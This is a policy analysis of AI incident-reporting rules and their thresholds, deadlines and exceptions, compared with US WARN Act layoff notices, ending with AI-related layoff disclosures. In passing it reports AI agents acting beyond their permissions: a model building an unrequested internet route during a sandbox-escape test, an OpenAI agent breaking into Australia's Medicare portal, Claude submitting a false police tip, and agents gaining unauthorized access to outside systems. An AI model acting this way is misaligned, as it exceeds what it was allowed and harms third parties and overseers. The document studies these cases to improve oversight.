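8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that others share?

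They then worked through ten incidents, asking what evidence was available at each point and how the result would change if some facts were different.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored espionage using Claude Code; sexualized deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; websites that planted propaganda in AI training data |
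| Alert other countries | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

As the paper describes them, none of the ten incidents clearly meets California's definition. But three of them did not warrant an international response under the paper's own criteria, and a state law has different purposes, so this does not show that the definition should have covered all ten.

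The test also has no independent answers to check its results against. The researchers chose the incidents, designed the criteria and judged the results, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. Their account of severity is hard to follow, because they write that the deepfakes and the psychological harm passed the severity test once they grouped related cases together, but also that neither reached the required level in any single category of harm. The exercise is more useful for finding weaknesses in the rules than for measuring how many incidents the rules miss.

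By comparing their criteria with the EU AI Act and SB 53, the researchers identified four features that could cause incidents to go unreported:

- The duty begins only after confirmed harm, even when the developer can see the danger but not the harm.
- The law assesses each incident separately.
- The legal test is one that developers can't apply in practice.
- The law treats continuous harm as if it were a single event.

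A plain-language summary by Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, lists only the first three.

The confirmed-harm requirement is the easiest of these to fix. Under the World Health Organization's rules, countries must report a single case of smallpox without waiting to see how many people catch it. A legislature could likewise require the theft of a frontier model's weights to be reported without waiting for confirmed harm. The paper quotes California's whistleblower law, under which property damage is enough to meet the harm requirement. The state's reporting duty is narrower, which makes the paper's criticism stronger.

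The EU's fundamental-rights category is hard to apply. A developer would have to identify every relevant obligation in EU law, decide what would infringe each one, and work out how an infringement would show up in its data. Gomez and Machado suggest testing such definitions on real cases in advance and agreeing on measurable substitutes. California's 50-person limit is easier to understand, but only because it leaves out a great deal.

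### Harm thresholds and repeated small incidents

California's limits of 50 people and $1 billion have much the same effect as the WARN Act's one-third rule. Both exclude events that are serious for the people involved but too small overall. Officials could learn as much about a model's dangers from an attack that kills 30 people as from one that kills 60.

The developer may be the first to estimate how much damage an incident did. The estimated cost of a cyberattack depends on whether it includes lost business, repairs and stolen data. A developer whose first estimate is $1.1 billion would have good reason to look for items to leave out. The Colombian purchasing officials faced a similar temptation when they estimated contract values, and an improbable number of their contracts were valued just under the limit.

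The EU's rules for technology failures at financial firms offer a middle option. Gomez and colleagues list several thresholds in those rules, including more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, and losses above €100,000. Using several modest thresholds lets an event qualify by its reach or duration even if its losses are hard to estimate.

California's SB 53 also refers to a "single incident" in its definition of catastrophic risk, and it has no rule for combining related incidents. Suppose a flaw lets an AI agent steal $60,000 from each of 20,000 people over six months. The losses total $1.2 billion, but the developer could count each theft as a separate incident. SB 1047 partly addressed this problem, since its definition of critical harm included damage from a "series of cyberattacks" on infrastructure.

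Real AI incidents can also repeat far more often than layoffs. At the peak of the Grok incident, users were making about 6,700 sexualized images an hour without the consent of the people shown. The series as a whole was plainly not a minor incident, even though a single image might look like one.

The WARN Act adds up layoffs within 90 days toward its notice threshold. For AI, it would be better to add up incidents that share a cause than those within a fixed period, because the same flaw can cause harm for years. The EU's financial rules already require firms to combine incidents with the same root cause. As with layoffs, the company should have to show that incidents were unrelated, since it has the technical records. Adding up each company's incidents would still miss a pattern spread across several developers, which only an authority that receives reports from all of them could find.

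Adding incidents together helps only when the incidents are distinct. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If a law treated this as one reportable event, OpenAI would have to report it permanently.

Gomez and colleagues propose that developers instead measure such harms continuously and report any unusual increase. Banks similarly compare their fraud losses with a normal level. But AI developers don't yet all measure these harms the same way, and each would have to choose its own baseline. A developer that started with a high rate of harm could continue at that rate without ever filing a report.

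### Tests and misuse

A developer can also avoid a report by describing an event differently. SB 53's exclusion for evaluations has a sensible purpose, because developers need to provoke dangerous behavior to study it. KQED describes a case in which a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from a closed computing environment and send a message. The model did so, which was the point of the test, but it then built a route to the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked for.

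Officials would learn little from a report about the escape beyond the test's result, but they should hear about events like the unrequested route. Since the developer designs the test, it can also describe the purpose broadly afterward so that the exclusion covers more behavior. To make this harder, the law could require developers to record before each test which behavior they intend to elicit, and it could end the exclusion as soon as a model affects a system outside the test.

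An exemption that is too broad can leave harmful incidents unreported, as happened under some data-breach laws. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites research by Kesari on states that exempted breaches of encrypted data. Companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key, which made the encryption useless. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

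A developer might also classify an incident as misuse by a person. SB 53 treats a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, or if it evades someone's control. In the stress test's espionage campaign, a Chinese-linked group used Claude Code within a system it had built to speed up its attacks. If a similar campaign did $2 billion of damage, the developer could say that the law did not apply because the hackers were supervising the model.

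How closely the hackers supervised the AI matters for deciding who is to blame, but much less for deciding whether officials should know about the attack. The same definition has no such condition for weapons, where helping a human attacker is enough. Extending that approach to cyberattacks would remove the incentive to argue about supervision.

Clearer wording would not prevent every dispute. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers exploited vague rules on disclosing safety defects. Some denied that defects existed or affected safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the problems it had disputed.

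### How low to set the trigger

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Mandatory systems generally cover severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries. Voluntary systems more often collect near misses, events that could have caused reportable harm but did not.

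Requiring a full report only for incidents that meet a high trigger lets officials give each case proper attention and spares developers from filling in long forms about trivial events. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has proposed a detailed template for mandatory reports that covers the severity of the harm, technical data, who was affected and the circumstances. It also recommends an independent agency to investigate what the first report leaves out.

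The higher the reporting threshold, the less a report is likely to add, because an event that kills more than 50 people will usually be investigated anyway. A high threshold also makes reports rare even when companies comply, so regulators can't tell from a lack of reports whether companies are following the law. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

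California has combined a high reporting threshold with a form of only four items, so the state will learn little about very few incidents. Ziosi and colleagues concluded in a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report that California would have to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

The short form would be more useful if the threshold for filing it were low. Near misses are far more common than accidents, so officials could learn from them before someone is badly hurt. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event.

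The usual objection to a low reporting threshold is that it would flood the agency with reports. If AI had five harmful incidents a year and 300 near misses for each, a ratio taken from healthcare, the agency would receive 1,500 near-miss reports. At 20 minutes each, a first reading would take 500 hours, or about a quarter of one employee's working year. That is manageable, but the ratio could be far higher for AI. Thousands of agents might each try something forbidden in a single test, and if every attempt counted, the important reports could be hard to find.

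A legislature could avoid most of this by listing a few dangerous events that a developer can recognize without measuring harm. These might include the theft of a frontier model's weights, a model accessing an outside system without authorization, and a model falsifying records that its developer uses to monitor it. The first report could be short, with a full one due only if officials ask. Wei and Heim suggest a similar two-stage approach for severe incidents. The list would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion and the unauthorized access to outside systems that Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterward, without requiring a report each time a model failed to escape.

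Less serious near misses could go to a voluntary channel. The best-known model is aviation's, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it instead of the aviation regulator and removes identifying details from the reports. With some exceptions, the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. Rail regulators copied the system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 US railroads joined.

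AI developers may behave more like the railroads. Wei and Heim note that these developers compete intensely, have been reluctant to share technical information, and have almost no labor unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary programs. Developers would also have a legal reason to hesitate, because a near miss they volunteered through the office that receives incident reports could become evidence against them. Under New York State Senate bill S. 8828, that office may pass reports on to the attorney general, who can sue a large developer for not following its own safety framework.

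The public is unlikely to report most of the incidents that mandatory reporting misses. In a European Commission poll, 10 percent of consumers who reported a problem with a product told a government agency, while 81 percent told the retailer or service provider. A voluntary channel for reporting AI incidents would probably work best if it also accepted reports from individual employees and from businesses that use the models, and if an agency that can't punish developers ran it.

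## Deadlines and the exceptions to them

An employer counts back 60 days from a layoff date it has chosen, while an AI developer counts forward from the day it discovers an incident. The developer can therefore report months after the event and still be on time. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each took more than eleven weeks to tell a public agency what one of the company's models had done to the agency's website, and apparently neither missed a legal deadline.

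### How the 60 days run

The 60 days are calendar days, and they run separately for each worker. If an employer closes a plant in stages, each worker must receive notice 60 days before their own job ends.

An employer that can't give an exact layoff date can announce a 14-day period instead. If it later postpones the layoff by less than 60 days, it must send another notice as soon as possible and refer to the earlier one, according to the regulation in GPO's *When may notice be extended?* (2013).

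The Congressional Research Service points out that neither the Act nor its regulations set a penalty for announcing a layoff that never happens. An employer could therefore try to protect itself by sending its workers a new notice every two months, whether or not it planned a layoff. The regulations prohibit this, since workers who always have a notice can't tell from it whether a layoff is coming.

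A layoff can also become subject to the notice requirement after it has begun. Suppose an employer lays off 80 of its 200 workers for four months, which is too short to count as a job loss. If the employer then extends the layoff to eight months, the law treats the original layoff as one that required notice. The employer can avoid this only by showing that the reason for the extension was unforeseeable when the layoff started.

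### New York's move from 60 to 90 days

The best evidence that companies respond to a deadline comes from New York. In February 2009, a new state law raised the required notice period from the federal 60 days to 90. The Cleveland Fed economists compared the notices that employers filed before and after the change. The median notice period rose from close to 60 days to close to 90 when the law took effect, and it has stayed near 90 since. The median did not rise in Illinois, which had passed its own notice law in 2005 but kept the 60-day period.

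The jump is hard to explain except by New York's law. The country was in a severe recession in early 2009, and sudden layoffs should have shortened notice periods. Illinois was in the same recession. Some of the later notices came from companies that had never had to file before, because New York's law also covers employers too small for the federal Act. But those companies are unlikely to have moved the median so close to the new legal minimum unless they were following the law.

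The comparison involves only two states, though. New Jersey also moved to 90 days in 2023, but its data were too noisy for the economists to draw a conclusion. The median covers only employers that filed. If employers that couldn't give 90 days' notice had stopped filing, the median would have risen without any worker getting a longer warning.

Even with these doubts, the result is much clearer than the evidence on state laws that cover more layoffs, which had no discernible effect on how many workers got notice. One likely reason is that employers that already file notices know the law and can meet a longer notice period by starting earlier, while those that have never filed must first learn that the law applies to them.

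For AI, this suggests that a deadline will mostly change when reports arrive and won't lead many more companies to report. Companies may also treat the deadline as a target, as the employers that gave exactly 60 days' notice seem to have done. If California allows 15 days, many reports will probably arrive around day 15.

### When employers may give less notice

The WARN Act lets employers give less than 60 days' notice in three situations. The U.S. Department of Labor's regulation on these exceptions, *20 CFR 639.9*, requires the employer to prove that its situation qualifies.

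The faltering company exception is for a business that is trying to save itself. It applies to closings but not to mass layoffs, and the regulation calls for a narrow reading. The employer must show that:

- it was actively seeking money or business when the 60-day notice would have been due
- it had a realistic chance of getting it
- the money or business would have let it keep the site open for a reasonable time
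- it reasonably believed, in good faith, that giving notice would have driven the lender or customer away

The test applies to the whole company, so a corporation with plenty of cash can't use the exception just because one of its plants is losing money.

The exception for unforeseeable business circumstances applies to both closings and layoffs. The cause is usually something sudden, dramatic and outside the employer's control, such as a strike at a major supplier or a main client canceling a large contract. The test is whether a similar employer, using reasonable commercial judgment, would have foreseen it. Employers do not have to predict the general economy accurately.

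The natural disaster exception requires the closing or layoff to result directly from an event such as a flood, earthquake or drought. A factory destroyed by a flood would qualify. A supplier that closes because the factory was its main customer would not, though it could argue that its loss was unforeseeable.

Under all three exceptions, the employer must still give as much notice as is practicable, even if that is after the jobs have ended, and briefly state why the notice is short. *The 'Faltering Company' and 'Unforeseen Business Circumstances' Exceptions Under The WARN Act*, a post by the law firm Kelley Drye, calls those two exceptions "a complete defense to liability" when a crisis forces a company to stop operating immediately. That makes sense for an employer that had no chance to warn anyone. But a factory that loses its main customer on March 1 and closes on April 15 could have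 told its workers in early March, so the exception should not excuse it for waiting until April 14.

### How courts have treated the exceptions

No agency compiles the reasons employers nationwide give for short notice, so it is hard to know how often they rely on an exception. Court cases provide partial evidence. Toledo Blade reporters James Drew and Steve Eder analyzed 226 federal lawsuits from the Act's first two decades. *WARN Act riddled with loopholes*, a summary of their findings by the journalists' association Investigative Reporters and Editors, reports that judges threw out more than half of the cases and, in most of those decisions, cited what it calls loopholes.

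Judges threw out at least 114 cases and cited a loophole in at least 58 of them. Those 58 cases were about a quarter of all the lawsuits. Some of the loopholes were the exceptions, since the examples include companies that said they couldn't have predicted bad financial times. Other companies used a separate defense, that they had tried their best to give notice. The summary doesn't give a figure for each.

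The numbers show that excuses for missing or late notice often succeed in court, even though the employer has to prove them. They don't show whether judges were too generous, because some of the employers must really have been surprised.

*Exceptions to the 60 Day WARN Notice Requirement*, guidance from the California Chamber of Commerce, describes a company that blamed its closing on its bank's refusal to renegotiate its credit. The company claimed the exception for unforeseeable business circumstances. The court rejected the claim because it decided that the refusal had not caused the closing. It pointed to evidence of a depressed market, more expensive raw materials and problems in the company's operations.

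The company also claimed the faltering company exception because it had been seeking new capital from the bank. The court rejected this too, since the company had no evidence that a WARN notice would have led the bank to refuse the money. Claiming this exception also weakened the company's other argument, because an employer that is asking its bank for a rescue knows it is in trouble and will find it harder to claim that a refusal was a surprise.

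An AI developer that reports late may have to defend a similar account of what it knew and when. If it says it discovered an incident in August, investigators could check its alerts and internal messages from June and July.

### AI reporting deadlines

California's 15-day deadline and its 24-hour deadline for imminent danger both start when an incident is discovered, according to the text of SB 53 published by Counsel Stack. New York will allow 72 hours, while Illinois and the EU set tiered deadlines, with less time for more urgent incidents.

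The table compares the rules in California, New York and the EU. The EU has one set of deadlines in Article 73 of the AI Act, for high-risk systems, and another in its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Discovering the incident |
| California, imminent danger | 24 hours | Discovering the danger |
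| New York | 72 hours | Having enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| EU, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Becoming aware of the incident |
| EU code of practice | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Becoming aware that the model was involved |

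The EU's deadlines for high-risk systems set the latest date by which a provider must report. The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. These rules do not apply yet.

California's 15-day deadline is long compared with those in other dangerous industries. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, describes the US rules for three of them. Nuclear plants have between 1 and 24 hours to notify their regulator, depending on the incident's severity. Laboratories have 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes, and airlines must report accidents immediately. Ortega proposes a limit of 24 hours for frontier AI developers.

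The comparison has a weakness, because people usually notice a plane crash or a laboratory spill at once, while a developer may not notice for months that one of its agents has broken into a website. A deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten that delay.

### What counts as discovery

SB 53's reporting section does not define discovery. A developer could claim it discovers an incident when an engineer first suspects one, when an inquiry confirms it, or when its lawyers decide it meets the legal definition.

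The choice can matter more than the length of the deadline. Suppose a frontier model escapes its developer's control and seriously injures someone. On day 10, the developer learns of the injury and has good reason to suspect its model. On day 30, its inquiry confirms the link. The table shows when the report would be due under each rule.

| Rule | Last day to report |
|---|---|
| New York | Day 13 |
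| California, if discovery means good reason to suspect | Day 25 |
| EU, high-risk systems | Day 25, or as soon as a causal link is reasonably likely |
| California, if discovery means confirmation | Day 45 |

If an incident counts as discovered only when it is confirmed, a slower investigation gives the developer more time to report. New York's rule mostly removes this advantage, because the 72 hours can begin during the investigation.

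The EU's outer limit serves the same purpose. If the duty to report began only once a provider had established a causal link, the provider could delay its report by taking longer to reach that conclusion. A provider might still argue that it was not aware of a "serious incident" until it knew its system had caused the harm, since causation is part of the definition.

The WARN test for unforeseeable circumstances compares the employer with a similar, reasonable one, so an employer can't excuse itself by failing to look ahead. An AI law could be similarly strict and start the clock when a reasonably careful developer would have discovered the incident. But very few companies train frontier models and their monitoring methods change quickly, so a court would struggle to decide what a careful developer does unless the state first set minimum standards for monitoring.

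### The Medicare portal breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research agency. Early on June 19, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

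By August 12, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach after reviewing billions of agent runs. On September 10, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it.

Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI had wanted to complete its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and that the company now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI apologized for both the unauthorized access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

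No Australian law set a deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic told the country's parliament that they could decide whether to notify anyone, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). California's SB 53 was in force, but the known facts don't seem to fit its definition of a critical safety incident, since no deaths or injuries were reported. Even if SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have reported to Cal OES, which has no duty to warn a foreign agency.

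The next table shows what a deadline could have changed, if the clock had started on August 12.

| Deadline | Report due | Days before the actual email |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | August 13 | 28 |
| 72 hours | August 15 | 26 |
| 15 days | August 27 | 14 |

The difference between 24 and 72 hours is small compared with the 54 days that may have passed before anyone at OpenAI knew. Even under the 15-day limit, the news would have come two weeks earlier.

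The Australian government was also slow. OpenAI had emailed an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, and staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. A 24-hour deadline for developers would achieve little if their reports then sat unread for longer than that. To prevent such delays, Ortega proposes that developers and the government name contacts in advance and use a phone line or inbox that staff monitor around the clock.

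In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and to create a regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could penalize companies that don't notify the government of cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". To make that enforceable, the bill will need to specify how many hours or days companies have to report and which event starts the count.

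### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled out the form, saying it might have information about a case. The site's records show the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. They learned of it when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after the model submitted it.

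*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays other news reports that Anthropic did not discover the tip for more than two months. Anthropic therefore told the police at most 19 days after discovering it. Under a 15-day deadline, the police would have heard at most four days earlier.

Here too, no deadline seems to have applied. Nobody was hurt, so the tip would not count as a critical safety incident in California, and New York's law was not yet in force. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this kind of behavior so far as minimal. That was partly luck, because detectives who received the tip would have needed to know within days that it was false, and would have had little reason to suspect that an AI model had written it.

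A shorter deadline would have helped in Australia, but in Philadelphia only faster detection would have made much difference. A legislature could require developers, within, say, two weeks of each test, to search the records of any agent that had internet access. Developers can already do this on a large scale. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity for signs of internet access, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.

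Such searches can still miss things. Anthropic published those results on September 9, before it discovered the Philadelphia tip. The scan may not have covered the relevant transcript, or the tip may have seemed minor compared with the break-ins Anthropic was looking for.

### A short notice first and a full report later

OpenAI's reason for waiting is a common argument against short deadlines. In the first few days, a company may know little about an incident and get some of it wrong. This happened to Anthropic in the summer of 2026. On July 30 it disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. To disclose incidents soon, it had searched about 141,000 transcripts with a quick automated method, which missed some of them. In August it found a fourth case, from January, which it disclosed on September 9.

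But waiting until the search was complete would have been worse, because the public would have heard about the first three cases almost six weeks later. The early disclosure did not stop Anthropic from adding the fourth.

A law can allow for this by requiring two reports. The developer would send a short notice within 24 or 72 hours of having reason to believe an incident had occurred. The notice would include the name of the affected system, the date, a contact and whether the incident was still going on. A full report on the cause, the damage and the developer's response would follow some weeks later. OpenAI could have written the short notice about Medicare in mid-August.

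EU rules already work roughly this way. Providers of high-risk systems may send an incomplete first report and finish it later. Companies that have signed the code of practice must update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of its resolution. In California, a developer that learns more after its first report may amend it but doesn't have to. The WARN Act is stricter, since employers that postpone a layoff must send a further notice.

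Staff have to write early notices while they are still containing the incident, and the agency will receive some false alarms. A company may also fear that a hasty statement will be used against it in court. A first notice of only a few lines will take little time to write. The law could state that sending it is not an admission of fault, and let developers withdraw a notice by explaining their mistake.

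Ortega's solution is to settle what counts as an incident before one happens. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to write down why it does not threaten national security. The developer would then have to report any event that weakened one of those claims. This could save time in an emergency, but Ortega concedes that it also gives developers a reason to make as few claims as possible. The proposal covers only models that are already public, so it would not have covered OpenAI's internal agent.

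### Delaying a report without canceling it

Developers will sometimes have good reasons to delay disclosing an incident. Details of a security flaw could help other attackers until someone fixes it, and the police may want time to investigate. These are stronger reasons to delay a public announcement than to delay a confidential notice to one agency. California's incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so SB 53 can reasonably omit a list of exceptions to its deadlines.

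If a legislature wants exceptions, the WARN regulations are a good starting point. A developer that reports late should have to prove that it had a valid reason, explain the delay and report as soon as it can. The lawsuits show that this may not be enough, because when the length of the delay depends on what was practicable or foreseeable, a court may have to decide how much delay was allowed long after the notice would have been useful. An AI law could avoid most of these disputes by setting a final date, such as 30 days after the original deadline, when the report is due whatever the reason for the delay.

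The developer should also have to tell the agency immediately that it is using an exception. Even a one-sentence notice would let officials ask questions and challenge the delay. If an exception canceled the duty to report altogether, a developer that wrongly believed it qualified would send nothing, and the agency would have no reason to check.

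## Asking employers whether AI caused the layoffs

An employer can send its layoff notice on time and still reveal little about why it is cutting jobs. New York tried to change that in March 2025 by adding a question about automation to its notice form. In roughly the first year, more than 160 companies filed notices, and none said AI or any other automation had played a part.

### New York's question

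Governor Hochul told New York's Department of Labor in January 2025 to collect more data from employers that file layoff notices. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) describes the resulting checkbox, which employers mark if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that marks it must then identify the technology, for example AI or robotic processes. Automation is one of 17 reasons on the form. Employers have instead given reasons such as economic circumstances, the end of a contract, bankruptcy, a sale of the business or relocation.

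HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reported the results in February. The companies that had filed included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had discussed adopting AI tools. In May, National Law Review also gave the number as "more than 160", so it may have used the February count, which covered only about eleven months.

There appears to be no later count. The state publishes employers' reasons, but some are uninformative. On November 30, 2026, it posted a notice from the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges covering 731 workers in Manhattan. The stated reason was "Other", according to Money Tracker Daily's *Weil, Gotshal & Manges Layoffs in New York* (2026).

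### A national count with a very different result

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US companies announce. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that companies cited AI for 142,393 cuts, or 21 percent of the total, from January to November 2026. They cited it for 54,694 cuts in the same months of 2025.

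| | New York's form | Challenger's count |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Companies that filed notices | Jobs that companies said they would cut |
| Area | New York State | United States |
| Period | March 2025 to early 2026 | January to November 2026 |
| Layoffs included | Those large enough to require notice | Announced cuts, whether or not they require notice |
| Source of the reason | The employer's answer to the state | The company's public explanation |

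The two periods barely overlap, and companies cited AI much more often in 2026 than in 2025. But Challenger had already counted tens of thousands of job cuts attributed to AI in 2025, when no New York filing mentioned automation.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If each of the 160 companies that filed in New York had a 5 percent chance of marking the box, the chance that none would mark it would be 0.95¹⁶⁰, or about 1 in 3,700. Even if each had only a 2 percent chance, the chance that none would mark it would be just 4 percent. Employers in New York must therefore be very unlikely to mark the box, whatever part AI plays in their layoffs.

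Challenger's count may also include jobs that companies cut because they expect AI to take over the work, even if no system is doing it yet. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that consumer products makers and insurers were now tying AI to "long-term plans for how the work gets done." A company that cuts jobs for this reason could tell investors about its AI plans and reasonably leave New York's box blank.

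### Why no company marked the box

AI may have caused few layoffs in New York. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which only 1 percent of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason they lost their jobs. If AI had been the main reason for 1 percent of New York's filings, and every company had answered truthfully, there would still be a 20 percent chance that none of 160 companies would have named AI.

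But New York asks whether automation *contributed* to the layoffs, so employers who answer truthfully should say yes more often than if it asked for the primary reason. Workers may also not know why they lost their jobs. Gallup noted that its figure could miss layoffs in which AI made a wider restructuring possible but the employer did not mention AI.

Some companies have also said elsewhere that AI reduced their workforces. Oracle reported in June 2026 that its workforce had fallen from 162,000 to 141,000 in a year. It stated separately that adopting AI "has resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce," but did not say how many of the 21,000 lost jobs were due to AI. The payments company Block cut its staff from about 10,000 to fewer than 6,000, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, credited AI in a letter to shareholders. These cases make it less likely that AI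 contributed to none of the layoffs that 160 companies reported to New York. They don't show that any company gave the state a false answer, since the cuts may have happened in other places or after the February count.

A second possibility is that employers can't tell how much of a layoff is due to AI. Suppose a company with 200 customer service agents buys software that lets each agent handle 25 percent more inquiries. In the same year, it loses customers, and inquiries fall by 40 percent.

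| What changes | Agents needed | Jobs cut |
|---|---|---|
| Only the software | 160 | 40 |
| Only the number of inquiries | 120 | 80 |
| Both | 96 | 104 |

The software accounts for 24 of the 104 cuts if the company counts the lost customers first, and 40 if it counts the software first. Neither order is more correct. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told National Law Review that most AI tools make workers more productive instead of directly replacing them, so cases like this one are probably common. Shared causes make it hard for an employer to give a number, but they are a weaker excuse for leaving New York's box blank, because the software plainly contributed to the layoff.

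The wording gives employers more room for doubt. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) calls the checkbox mandatory but notes that the state has not defined "artificial intelligence" or "robotic process." A National Law Review article is less certain that employers have to answer, because the legislature never added the question to the WARN statute. It also says employers may wonder whether AI must be the only reason for a layoff. A lawyer quoted in SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act* had complained that the governor's original proposal did not explain how employers should present the information or how the state would use it.

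Vague wording alone would probably have led at least a few companies to mark the box, because they would have interpreted the question in different ways. None did, so something must have pushed them all toward the same response. Part of the reason may be that an employer in doubt can leave the box blank.

Concern for reputation also discourages employers from naming AI. Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a human resources software company, told Bloomberg that there was "real reputational risk" in attributing a layoff to AI, according to Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). An employer that blames automation in its notice gains nothing by it and tells the people it is dismissing that a machine will do their work.

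An employer faces no penalty for leaving the AI checkbox blank, since the penalties that Gutstein and Uddin describe are for failing to file a notice. A deliberately false answer might break a general law against false official filings, but the state would have to prove what the employer believed about its own reasons. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

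Employers probably leave the box blank mainly because they fear bad publicity and face no penalty. Genuine doubt about the cause of the layoffs makes this easier, because they can do it without feeling that they have lied.

### The incentive to credit AI

Companies have a different incentive when they talk to investors. Blaming a layoff on weak sales makes a company look troubled, while crediting it to AI makes the company look efficient. Some of the cuts in Challenger's count may therefore have had little to do with AI. The count could also be too low, because it leaves out AI's part in a layoff if the company doesn't mention it.

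SkillSyncer, a layoff tracker whose count is also based on company disclosures, reports a much higher share than Challenger's 21 percent. It had recorded 267 layoff events by July 1, 2026, and found that companies explicitly cited AI or automation as a contributing cause in 56 percent of them. However, Challenger's figure is a share of jobs rather than events, and the two counts may include different companies.

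Researchers could test how much the audience matters by finding companies that attributed a layoff to AI in a letter to shareholders and checking what they told New York about it. If most left the box blank, the state would know its question wasn't working, even without knowing which of the two explanations was true.

### California's SB 951

Governor Newsom signed SB 951 on September 30, 2026, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, and Giella reports that it takes effect in July 2027. AP's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that it requires written notice to workers if AI is responsible for mass layoffs. California employers already had to notify workers of a mass layoff, whatever the reason, and the new law changes what the notice must include.

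The additional content is for layoffs that AI or other automated technology causes "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating jobs. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), the employer must then include:

- the number, occupations and locations of the layoffs that are substantially due to the technology
- the job functions that the technology will take over
- the category or type of technology
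- a statement at the top that the notice is for "a technology displacement"

The state's Employment Development Department must publish summaries of these notices, including a statewide one every quarter.

This is much better than a checkbox. The law defines AI, although broadly, and other people can check some of the answers. If an employer writes in a notice that software will take over invoice processing, the laid-off workers know whether that was their job, and colleagues who stay can see who or what does it afterward.

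The weakness is that an employer has to provide these facts only if it decides that AI was a substantial cause. In the customer service example, the software accounted for between 23 and 38 percent of the cuts. The law sets no percentage, so lawyers could disagree about whether that is substantial. An employer that decides it wasn't can send an ordinary notice that doesn't mention the software.

An employer may pay no penalty for a wrong decision. Littler notes that SB 951 did not change the penalties in California's layoff notice law, which include up to $500 a day for failing to give notice. The new law has no separate penalty for leaving out the AI details, though a court might decide that a notice without them is not a proper notice.

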